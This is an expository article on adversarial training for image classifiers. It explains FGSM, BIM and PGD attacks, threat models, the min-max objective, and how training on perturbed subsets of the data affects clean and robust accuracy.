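# Adversarial training on perturbed subsets of the data, and how its benefit is measured on clean and perturbed test sets

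## Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce perturbed data

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool. A developer alters some training inputs with a known attack, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on them so that it learns to classify such inputs correctly. Most research on the method deals with image classifiers, where the attack changes pixel values, often by too little for a person to notice. Developers often alter only part of the training data, called the *perturbed subset*. Its share of the whole is the *perturbed fraction*.

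To check whether adversarial training has helped, the developer compares the accuracy of the *adversarially trained model* with that of a *standard model*, trained only on clean data, on both a clean test set and a perturbed one. The *training attack* perturbs the training inputs, and the *test attack* perturbs the test inputs. The two attacks may use the same algorithm or different ones.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

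A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network does this by computing a probability for each label and choosing the most probable one. The *loss* $L(x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30.

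Training lowers the average loss by changing the model's parameters. It uses the gradient, which lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the *input*. This gradient has one entry per pixel, and a positive entry means that brightening that pixel slightly would raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so attacks on neural networks take little computation.

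An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a model err, without changing the input's correct label. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) showed a phone app a printed photograph of a washer, which it recognised, and then slightly altered prints, which it misclassified. Because an attack can fail, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the term "candidate adversarial image" and reserves "misclassified adversarial image" for cases where the attack works. Here, "adversarial example" covers both failed and successful attacks, since a training set or test set normally contains both.

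Work on adversarial examples predates deep learning. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces it back to 2004 research on linear spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they reduced several networks' accuracy to 0% with changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, digits under random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which a person can hardly read, were still classified correctly 51% of the time.

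### Threat models, budgets and accuracy

A *threat model* specifies which alterations an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. The alterations are usually limited by a *perturbation budget* ε, the maximum size allowed under a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank alterations differently. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 2.8, whereas turning a single pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 under both. Units also vary, so a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale is about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale.

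Limiting the norm of a perturbation is meant to keep an image's label the same, but too large a bound fails to do this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) criticises an earlier result at ε = 0.7 because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could then recover the label. A norm bound can also exclude changes that a person would overlook. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, mentions small rotations and translations, which can change many pixels a great deal while leaving the object plainly recognisable.

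The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model fully and uses its gradients. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different model and reuses it on the target. Transfer works because models make many of the same mistakes, but it can work better in one direction than the other. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST until neither made any errors on the training images. They then perturbed those images, causing a 100% error rate in the network each set was made for. The set made for the larger network caused a 20.3% error rate in the smaller one, while the set made for the smaller network caused only a 6.6% error rate in the larger.

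With an attack $A$ and a budget fixed, two quantities describe a model on $N$ labelled test inputs:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(A(x_i)) = y_i].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The second formula depends on the attack $A$, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the budget. A model can classify inputs correctly under a weak attack but misclassify them under a stronger one with the same budget, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst permitted perturbation. For this reason, evaluators later settled on standard sets of attacks such as AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and is parameter-free.

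### The fast gradient sign method and the linear account

The search that Szegedy and colleagues ran was slow, since it solved an optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right).$$

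To apply the fast gradient sign method, the attacker runs the model on $x$, computes the loss for the correct label, and takes the gradient $g$ of that loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker then moves each pixel by exactly ε in the direction given by the sign of its entry in $g$, regardless of the entry's size. In practice, the attacker also clips the results to the legal pixel range.

The attack can ignore the sizes of the gradient entries and use only their signs because of the ℓ∞ budget. For a small change δ, the loss is roughly $L(x, y) + g \cdot \delta$, where $g \cdot \delta$ is the sum over pixels of gradient times change. If no pixel may move by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel moves the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, however small its effect. The predicted rise in loss is then ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under an ℓ2 budget,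 the best step would instead be the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, which moves the pixels with the largest gradient entries most.

For a linear model, the approximation of the score is exact, and the attack can be worked out by hand. Take a classifier with 100 inputs and 100 weights, some equal to +0.1 and the rest to −0.1. Its score is the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and it predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Suppose the correct label is positive and the clean score is +0.6. With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the 100 changes together lower it by 1.0, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The new score is −0.4, and the classifier misclassifies the input. An ε just above 0.06 would have been enough.

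Noise that moves each input by +0.1 or −0.1 at random has the same size as the attack under both norms. Each input still shifts the score by 0.01, but the shifts have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, so a typical noisy score lies between +0.5 and +0.7. The noise flips the answer only if more than 80 of the 100 moves lower the score, which happens less than once in a billion draws.

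The gap widens with the number of inputs. If $n$ weights have size $m$, FGSM shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$ and noise typically shifts it by $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 in the example and 28 for an MNIST image. This is the core of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples. The ℓ∞ size of a perturbation does not grow with the number of pixels, but its effect on a linear score does, so many negligible changes can add up to a large one in a high-dimensional input. Researchers had earlier attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, and that designers chose near-linear components because they are easier to train.

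The evidence for this is largely that FGSM succeeds. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a logistic regression model that tells 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and it made a maxout network, a deep network built from piecewise linear units, misclassify 89.4% of the test images. The first result is expected, because logistic regression has a linear score and FGSM therefore finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. The maxout result is more informative because a step computed from the slope at one point caused most of the possible errors in a deep network. The network may still not be close to linear across the whole perturbation budget, and attacks that account for curvature do better, as the next part shows.

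Experiments also show that random noise is a weak attack. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial changes, caused no errors in the two small networks described above. Training on noise also does little to protect against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images with random changes of up to ε per pixel, and on images with every pixel moved by exactly +ε or −ε at random. These networks misclassified 90.4% and 86.2% of FGSM examples respectively, about as many as the network trained without noise. A test set perturbed with random noise may be useful for other purposes, such as checking how a model handles images from poor cameras, but high accuracy on it is very little evidence that the model resists attacks.

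### Taking several steps: the basic iterative method

FGSM reads the slope once, at the clean input, and then goes the full distance. On a curved loss surface the slope may have changed or reversed by the time it arrives. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in their paper on printed images, takes shorter steps and reads the slope again after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\!\left\{ x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\right)\right\}.$$

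Here α is the step size, smaller than ε. The clipping operation treats each pixel separately and enforces the budget and the legal pixel range together:

$$\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{z\} = \min\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; z\}\}.$$

With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and if a step takes it to 109, clipping brings it back to 108. A pixel that starts at 250 may range from 242 to 255, because 255 is the brightest value in an 8-bit image. Clipping is always relative to the original image, so no pixel changes by more than ε however many steps the attacker takes. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. In both cases, a pixel can reach the edge of its range with a few steps left over.

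A one-dimensional example shows what the extra steps buy. Let the input be a single number, let δ be the change to it, and suppose that the loss changes by δ − 5δ². The curve rises from zero, peaks at δ = 0.10, and is back at zero by δ = 0.20. With ε = 0.2, FGSM finds a positive slope at the start and jumps to 0.20, where the loss is exactly what it was before the attack. BIM with steps of 0.05 moves to 0.05, finds the slope still positive, moves to 0.10, and finds the slope zero. It stops there with a gain of 0.05, the largest available. (With steps of 0.04 it would end up hopping between 0.08 and 0.12, for a gain of 0.048 at either point.)

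How much this matters depends on the perturbation budget ε. At ε = 0.1 or less, FGSM would do as well as any attack on this curve, because the slope keeps the same sign all the way to the edge of the allowed range. At ε = 0.3, FGSM would move the input to a point where the loss is 0.15 lower than at the clean input, making the perturbed input easier to classify than the original.

Measurements on real images show a somewhat similar pattern. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a standard image network, on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM cut accuracy by about half even at the smallest ε. Accuracy stayed at roughly that level as ε rose to 32 and approached zero only near 128, where the perturbation made the images unrecognisable to people too. BIM was the stronger attack for ε below 48.

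But BIM may not find a perturbation close to the worst one in the budget. In their ImageNet study of adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues compared BIM with a variant that uses the same step size and number of steps but moves towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. At ε = 16, a standard model correctly classified 25.9% of images perturbed by BIM and 0.7% of those perturbed by the variant. Testing with BIM alone would have greatly overstated the model's robustness.

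### Projected gradient descent and the random start

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general name for a method from constrained optimisation: take a gradient step, and if it leaves the permitted region, return to the nearest permitted point. As an attack it climbs the loss, and for an ℓ∞ budget the return to the nearest point is the same clipping that BIM uses. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack in 2017, as a way to approximate the inner half of the min-max objective behind adversarial training. In their experiments the attack begins at a random point within the budget:

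$$x_0 = x + u,\quad u_i \sim \text{Uniform}[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon], \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\!\left( x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\right)\right).$$

The symbol $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ is the projection back into the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The attacker can repeat the whole procedure from new random points, called restarts, and the attack counts as successful on an input if any run succeeds.

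The random start addresses a remaining weakness of BIM. Suppose the curve in the one-dimensional example had a second, higher peak at δ = −0.15, with a dip between it and zero. BIM starts at zero, where the slope is positive, so it climbs to 0.10 and misses the higher peak. A run that starts to the left of the dip climbs the higher peak instead.

How much this adds depends on how much the peaks differ in height. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at many distinct peaks of similar height, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will find much better perturbations than PGD. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from few images and from the same kind of search it is meant to support. Mądry and colleagues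 acknowledge that this search would miss a high, narrow peak that gradient steps rarely reach.

Attacks with more steps and restarts still lower accuracy further. Their adversarially trained MNIST model, at ε = 0.3, classified 95.6% of test images correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under one PGD run of 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 20 restarts of 100 steps each.

### Loose names

*On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) distinguishes BIM, which starts at the original input, from PGD, which starts at a random point with optional restarts. Many authors do not keep to this distinction. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, lists Iterative FGSM and I-FGSM as other names for BIM. Mądry and colleagues describe multi-step FGSM as "essentially" PGD, and the MIT lecture notes define PGD as starting at the original input, which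 makes it the same as BIM.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) uses a variant of BIM that stops at the first image the model misclassifies. Such an image lies only just across the boundary between two labels, so it is less likely to fool a different model than an image produced by running all the steps, and it makes a milder training example. A paper that reports only "PGD, ε = 8" leaves out the starting point, the step size, the number of steps, the number of restarts and the stopping rule, any of which can change the result.

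Galib and Bashyal's own results show how much settings can change the ranking of the attacks. They applied all three to time-series models, including a recurrent network that used brain recordings to classify whether a person's eyes were open. Its accuracy fell from 82.46% on clean data to 58.54% under FGSM, 62.43% under PGD and 72.83% under BIM, so the one-step FGSM was the strongest attack and BIM, its multi-step extension, was the weakest. Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM does poorly because it starts at the original input, but FGSM starts there too. A likelier cause is that they tuned the budget, step size and number of steps separately for each attack and model, so the three attacks may not have used the same budget.

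## Why training on perturbed data should make a model robust

Standard training lowers the loss at the clean training inputs, and nothing in it keeps the loss low a short distance away. Adversarial training lowers the loss at perturbed inputs directly. For this to yield a model that resists attacks once it is in use, four things have to be true:

1. The training attack finds nearly the worst perturbation in the budget.
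2. The network can fit the perturbed examples, so that training brings its loss on them close to zero.
3. What the network learns from the training inputs holds for new inputs.
4. What it learns against the training attack holds against other attacks.

A low enough loss on perturbed inputs implies robustness. A classifier that errs on an input gives the correct label a probability of at most 0.5, so its loss there is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the loss stays below 0.69 for every perturbation within the budget, none of them can make the model err on that input. If the worst-case loss averages 0.10 over the training set, an attacker can fool the model on at most 0.10/0.69, or about 14%, of the training inputs. This bound covers every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented. But it requires the true worst-case loss, and a developer sees only the loss that the training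 attack reached.

There is some reason to believe each premise. Gradient steps climb the loss, and runs from different starting points end at about the same height. Large networks can represent very complicated functions. New inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, so patterns that survive attack in thousands of training images should also appear in new ones. And if the training attack already comes close to the maximum, other attacks with the same budget have little left to gain. (That last reason doesn't extend to larger budgets or to other kinds of change, such as rotations.)

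Each premise can also be tested separately. Running a stronger attack on the same model, with more steps or restarts, would reveal a weak training attack. The loss on perturbed training examples shows whether the network fits them. Comparing robust accuracy on training and test inputs shows whether robustness carries over to new inputs, and testing with attacks not used in training shows whether it extends to other attacks.

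### Two objectives

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the clean loss and the FGSM loss, where θ stands for the model's parameters:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

They set α = 0.5, their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. They recomputed the perturbed images throughout training, so the model always trained on examples computed for its current parameters. They compared this to mining for hard examples because, out of all the slightly altered versions of an image, the model trains on one that is especially hard for it to classify.

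Mądry and colleagues instead start from the property they want the final model to have, which is a low loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the developer looks for parameters that keep the loss low under that perturbation. FGSM, BIM and PGD solve the inner problem approximately. Training only on FGSM examples treats the loss as linear in the input when solving it.

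The min-max objective needs no separate clean term because the zero perturbation is always in $S$, so the worst-case loss is never below the clean loss. But adding a clean term can change which model scores better. Suppose model A has a clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of 0.60 under attack, and model B has 0.25 and 0.45. With a weight of 0.5 on each loss, the sum is 0.325 for A and 0.35 for B, so A is better. Under the min-max objective, B is better because its loss under attack is lower.

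### One training step

In their MIT lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues give a training algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of inputs $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$.
2. Hold the parameters θ fixed and attack each input, which gives a perturbation $\delta_i$.
3. Hold the perturbed inputs fixed and update the parameters, where $B$ is the batch size and η the learning rate:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

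For the weighted sum, step 3 also includes the gradient at the clean inputs. The attack starts again before each update because the previous update changed the model. With a seven-step PGD attack, each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

Step 3 takes the gradient at the perturbed input because that is where the developer wants the loss to fall. It is less obvious why the developer may treat $\delta_i$ as a constant, since the worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss over all permitted perturbations. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

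$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

A small change in θ slightly shifts the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss. But the loss barely changes under such a small shift, so the shift has no first-order effect on φ.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds approximate local peaks rather than the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They also claimed that when several perturbations tie for the worst, stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the right direction depends on all the tied perturbations together.

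Reducing the loss under one worst-case perturbation can increase the worst-case loss when another perturbation is equally bad. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two perturbations tie for the worst. The loss has gradient (2, 1) under the first and (−1, 1) under the second. A step of size 0.1 against the first gradient changes the parameters by (−0.2, −0.1). The first loss falls by 0.5, but the second rises by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises too. With a smaller step, the second loss still rises, but by less. Lowering only the second parameter by 0.1 would reduce both losses by 0.1.

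It is unclear how often this happens in real training. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues' corrected method improved robustness faster than PGD training early on. But PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two very common components, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. Mądry and colleagues also saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. The case for step 3 therefore rests more on experiments than on the theorem.

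### Logistic regression, where the objective has a formula

Because FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the inner maximisation has a solution on paper. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 and the score be $w \cdot x + b$. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)})$. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is a negative number times $yw$, so FGSM adds $-\varepsilon y \operatorname{sign}(w)$ to the input. Multiplying the new score by $y$, and using $y^2 = 1$, gives

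$$y(w \cdot x_{\text{adv}} + b) = y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss on FGSM examples is then

$$\ln\!\big(1 + \exp(-y(w \cdot x + b) + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1)\big).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result, though their printed formula gives the penalty the wrong sign when $y = -1$. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses the form above. In the earlier example with 100 weights, the penalty is 1.0, and the attack raises the loss from 0.44 to 0.91.

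The formula resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds λ times the ℓ1 norm of the weights to the loss to keep them small. Weight decay adds the norm outside the loss, so it pushes every weight towards zero with the same force λ throughout training. In adversarial training the norm is inside the logarithm, and the push equals ε times the probability that the model gives the wrong label on the perturbed input. In the example that probability is 0.60, so the push is 0.06. If the score under attack were +5, the probability would be 0.007 and the push less than 0.001. The penalty therefore fades once the model is confident under attack. It remains if the model cannot classify the perturbed inputs correctly, and adversarial training then makes underfitting worse.

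Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training worked much better than ℓ1 weight decay on MNIST. Adversarial training of maxout networks worked well with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied ℓ1 weight decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the network with over 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit. Weight decay overestimates the damage a perturbation can do to a network with many outputs, because no single perturbation can align with every output's weights at once.

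The penalty also changes which inputs the model relies on. Suppose an input carries a cue of strength μ that points to the correct label, and the model gives it a positive weight $w$. The cue adds $w\mu$ to the clean score but only $w(\mu - \varepsilon)$ to the score under attack, so a cue weaker than ε helps on clean data but lowers the score under attack.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and there is one cue of strength 0.5 and 400 cues of strength 0.05, all free of noise. Standard training from zero weights gives each cue a weight proportional to its strength, say 0.5 for the strong cue and 0.05 for each weak one. The strong cue then adds 0.25 to the score and the weak ones together add 1.00, for a clean score of 1.25. The absolute weights sum to 20.5, so the attack subtracts 2.05, which lowers the score to −0.80 and makes the model's answer wrong. A model that keeps only the strong cue has a lower clean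 score of 0.25, but the attack reduces it only to 0.20, so the answer stays correct.

Feng and Paudice proved that training finds such a solution in the linear case. If some linear classifier can correctly label every permitted perturbation of the training data, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the widest margin under attack. In the example, this direction puts no weight on the 400 weak cues.

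Training may take a long time to approach the ideal direction. Feng and Paudice showed that, on one small data set, the distance from that direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t after t steps. This expression is still about 0.19 at a million steps and 0.12 at a trillion. They also proved that for any budget and any number of steps, there is a data set on which the loss stays above its minimum by at least a fixed amount that depends only on the budget. So even when a linear model can fit the perturbed data, no fixed number of steps is enough for every data set.

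### From weak cues to features in networks

Mądry and colleagues found a similar shift when they inspected their adversarially trained MNIST network. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of the three returned zero for any pixel darker than some threshold. If the threshold were 0.5 and ε were 0.3, no attack could change the output for a pixel darker than 0.2. When the researchers built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled them on every test image, so the sparse filters are evidently only part of what the original network had learned.

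*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) extended the argument about weak cues to a two-layer network. In its model, a few patches of an image contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak one, such as the texture of its fur. In one simulation, each input had one patch with a feature of strength 2 and 15 with a feature of strength 1. The budget was 1.2, enough to erase a weak feature but not the strong one.

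Early in training, the network learns each feature at a rate that depends on the sum of the cubed strengths. This sum is 2³ = 8 for the strong feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the weak ones, so the network learns the weak ones first. In standard training, it soon classifies everything correctly using the weak features, the gradients shrink, and it never learns much of the strong feature. Adversarial training begins the same way because the attack has little effect while the weights are small. Once the network depends on the weak features, the attack can erase them, and the network stops learning them. The strong feature keeps 0.8 of its strength under attack, and the network continues to learn it. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about the 150th of 1,000 rounds and then started to rise.

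Li and Li proved that on data of this kind, adversarial training produces a model that is almost always correct on new inputs under any permitted perturbation. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that robustness carries over to new inputs, but only for a two-layer network, a one-step training attack and very tidy data. Their measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) agree with the theory but are weaker evidence than they appear. They made the "robust" test images by rebuilding photographs from the internal representation of an adversarially trained network. Other adversarially trained networks might do well on these images simply because those networks resemble the one that produced the images.

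Later work complicates the division into strong and weak features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) followed several architectures through training. The networks relied increasingly on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, until their robust accuracy peaked. They then relied more on features specific to one class, and their robustness on new inputs declined. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features. It offers the hypothesis that this happens because every feature an attacker can flip adds to the loss, much like the penalty in logistic regression.

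*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) finds that only some successful attacks exploit non-robust features. Others exploit what the paper calls adversarial bugs, which involve no useful feature. The paper also finds that robust features can themselves contain non-robust ones, so a standard model trained on images reduced to their robust features can still learn non-robust features. This is a reason to attack the model throughout training instead of cleaning the data once beforehand.

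### How closely PGD solves the inner problem

No formula gives the worst perturbation for a deep network, so the evidence that PGD comes close to it is indirect. Most of that evidence comes from Mądry and colleagues' experiment with 100,000 random starts per image, where the final losses clustered closely. In a smaller experiment with 20 runs per image, the loss levelled off after a few steps.

The peaks of the loss were about as far apart as two random points in the perturbation budget, and the loss dipped along the line between them. For training, a single PGD run should be nearly as good as the best of many, since it hardly matters which peak it reaches.

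Mądry and colleagues did the same with standard and adversarially trained networks. The losses clustered in both, but at much lower values in the adversarially trained networks. If training had removed only the peak that the attack found each time, some of the 100,000 runs should have found others. Even so, 100,000 starts cover very little of the space, since the allowed perturbations of one MNIST image form a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

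### Whether the network can fit the perturbed examples

To fit clean data, a network only needs a decision boundary that separates the points by class, but to fit every perturbation allowed under an ℓ∞ budget, it has to keep a whole box around each point on the correct side. A straight line that separates the points may still cut through several of these boxes.

A linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training point and still give different outputs at different points. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a network with at least one hidden layer can in principle do both, because with enough units it can approximate any function. Their argument does not establish how large the network must be or whether training will find the right parameters. For adversarial training, they enlarged their maxout network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer.

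To test the effect of network size, Mądry and colleagues started with a very small network on MNIST, with 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and a hidden layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. They trained each version on clean, FGSM and PGD examples with ε = 0.3. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits accurately, but under PGD training they gave the same answer to every image. Larger networks did learn, and the loss on PGD examples fell as size increased.

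On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, a standard residual network trained with PGD reached 79.4% accuracy on clean data and 43.7% under a 20-step PGD attack. Making its layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy to 87.3%, but accuracy under attack only to 45.8%. These test accuracies depend on both how well the network fits the training examples and how well it handles new ones. Training loss measures fit more directly, and it fell with size. The results strongly suggest that a network can be too small for adversarial training, but give little reason to think that size alone will make it robust.

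A network may also fail to fit because the optimiser gets stuck. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that on MNIST the training loss hardly fell when ε was above about 0.35. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate or the attack settings made little difference. They then took a network already trained at ε = 0.3 and trained it for five more passes through the data at ε = 0.4. The loss fell sharply, and the network correctly classified 90% of test images under a 200-step PGD attack at ε = 0.4, compared with 15% for a model trained only at ε = 0.3.

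The network that failed from random weights had the same architecture, so it was large enough. Starting from a standard model's weights did not help, but gradually raising ε during training worked about as well, reaching 91%. Success was limited on CIFAR-10, where moving from ε = 8/255 to 32/255 left a model with 33% accuracy on clean data and 16% under attack, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

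Shaeiri and colleagues also reduced the training loss on MNIST at ε = 0.5 and above. With perturbations that large, the attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no network can fit the perturbed data. The training attack must therefore have missed perturbations that would have defeated the network. A low loss on perturbed training examples is evidence of a good fit only if the attack that produced them was strong.

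## Perturbing only part of the training data

Developers often perturb only part of the training data to save computation. If a developer attacks a share ρ of the images with a K-step attack and trains on the rest unaltered, each image takes 1 + ρK gradient computations per update on average. For seven-step PGD and ρ = 0.25, this is 2.75, compared with 8 when every image is attacked, so training should run about 2.9 times faster. The term "perturbed subset" can refer to at least five different arrangements, and the amount of robustness lost depends on which one the developer uses.

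Take 50,000 training images, a perturbed fraction of 20%, and training that passes through the data 100 times.

1. The developer attacks a fifth of every minibatch, the small group of images behind one parameter update. If the choice is random, each image comes under attack about 20 times, and the chance that a given image never does is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion.
2. The developer picks 10,000 images at the start and attacks only those, once in every pass. The model never sees the other 40,000 perturbed.
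3. The developer picks 10,000 images, attacks them for several passes, and then picks again with the help of the current model. With a new choice every 10 passes, anywhere from 10,000 to 50,000 images come under attack at some point.
4. The developer attacks 10,000 images once, using a model that already exists, and appends the perturbed copies to the data. The training set now has 60,000 images, so the perturbed fraction is 16.7% and not 20%.
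5. The developer gives FGSM, BIM and PGD a separate portion each. This can go together with any of the other four arrangements.

With 50,000 training images and 100 epochs, attacking a fifth of every minibatch takes a million attacks, and so does attacking a fixed set of 10,000 images in every epoch. The appeal of perturbing the fixed set once and reusing the copies is that it takes only 10,000 attacks. How a method treats the images it doesn't attack also matters, since some methods train on them as clean images and others leave them out.

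### Why copies made once grow stale

A perturbation computed from a model's gradient can lose its effect as training changes the model. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 100 weights of equal size, FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowered the score by 1.0. If further training reverses the sign of 20 weights, the stored perturbation still lowers the score through 80 inputs but raises it through the other 20, for a net drop of 0.6. If training reverses 50 weights, the stored perturbation has no effect on the score. In both cases the model is as vulnerable as before, because a fresh attack would still lower the score by 1.0.

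Training on stored perturbed copies removes the inner maximisation from the min-max objective. Training then lowers the average loss at a fixed set of points, and nothing in the objective keeps the loss low at other points within the perturbation budget.

Training on stored copies alone can ruin a model's clean accuracy. In the earlier example, one strong cue has a value of 0.5 and 400 weak cues each have a value of 0.05. FGSM with ε = 0.1 against the standard model lowers every cue by 0.1, to 0.4 and −0.05, so the weak cues in the copies point to the wrong label. A new model trained only on these copies gives the strong cue a weight of 0.4 and each weak cue a weight of −0.05. Its score is 1.16 on the copies, which is correct, and −0.80 on the clean inputs, which is wrong. Appending the copies to the clean originals avoids this failure. With equal numbers of both, the weak cues average to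 zero and the model relies on the strong one.

The experimental evidence for staleness is indirect. Kurakin and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16 using one Inception v3 network, then tested them on a second network with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The FGSM images caused error rates of 65% in the first network and 52% in the second. For BIM the rates were 78% and 51%, and for the iterative attack towards the least likely label they were 100% and 32%. Such a network misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so the attack that was strongest against the first network raised the second network's error rate by only about 10 percentage points. Two separately trained networks may differ more than two stages of a single training run, so perturbed copies probably lose their strength more slowly within a run than these figures suggest.

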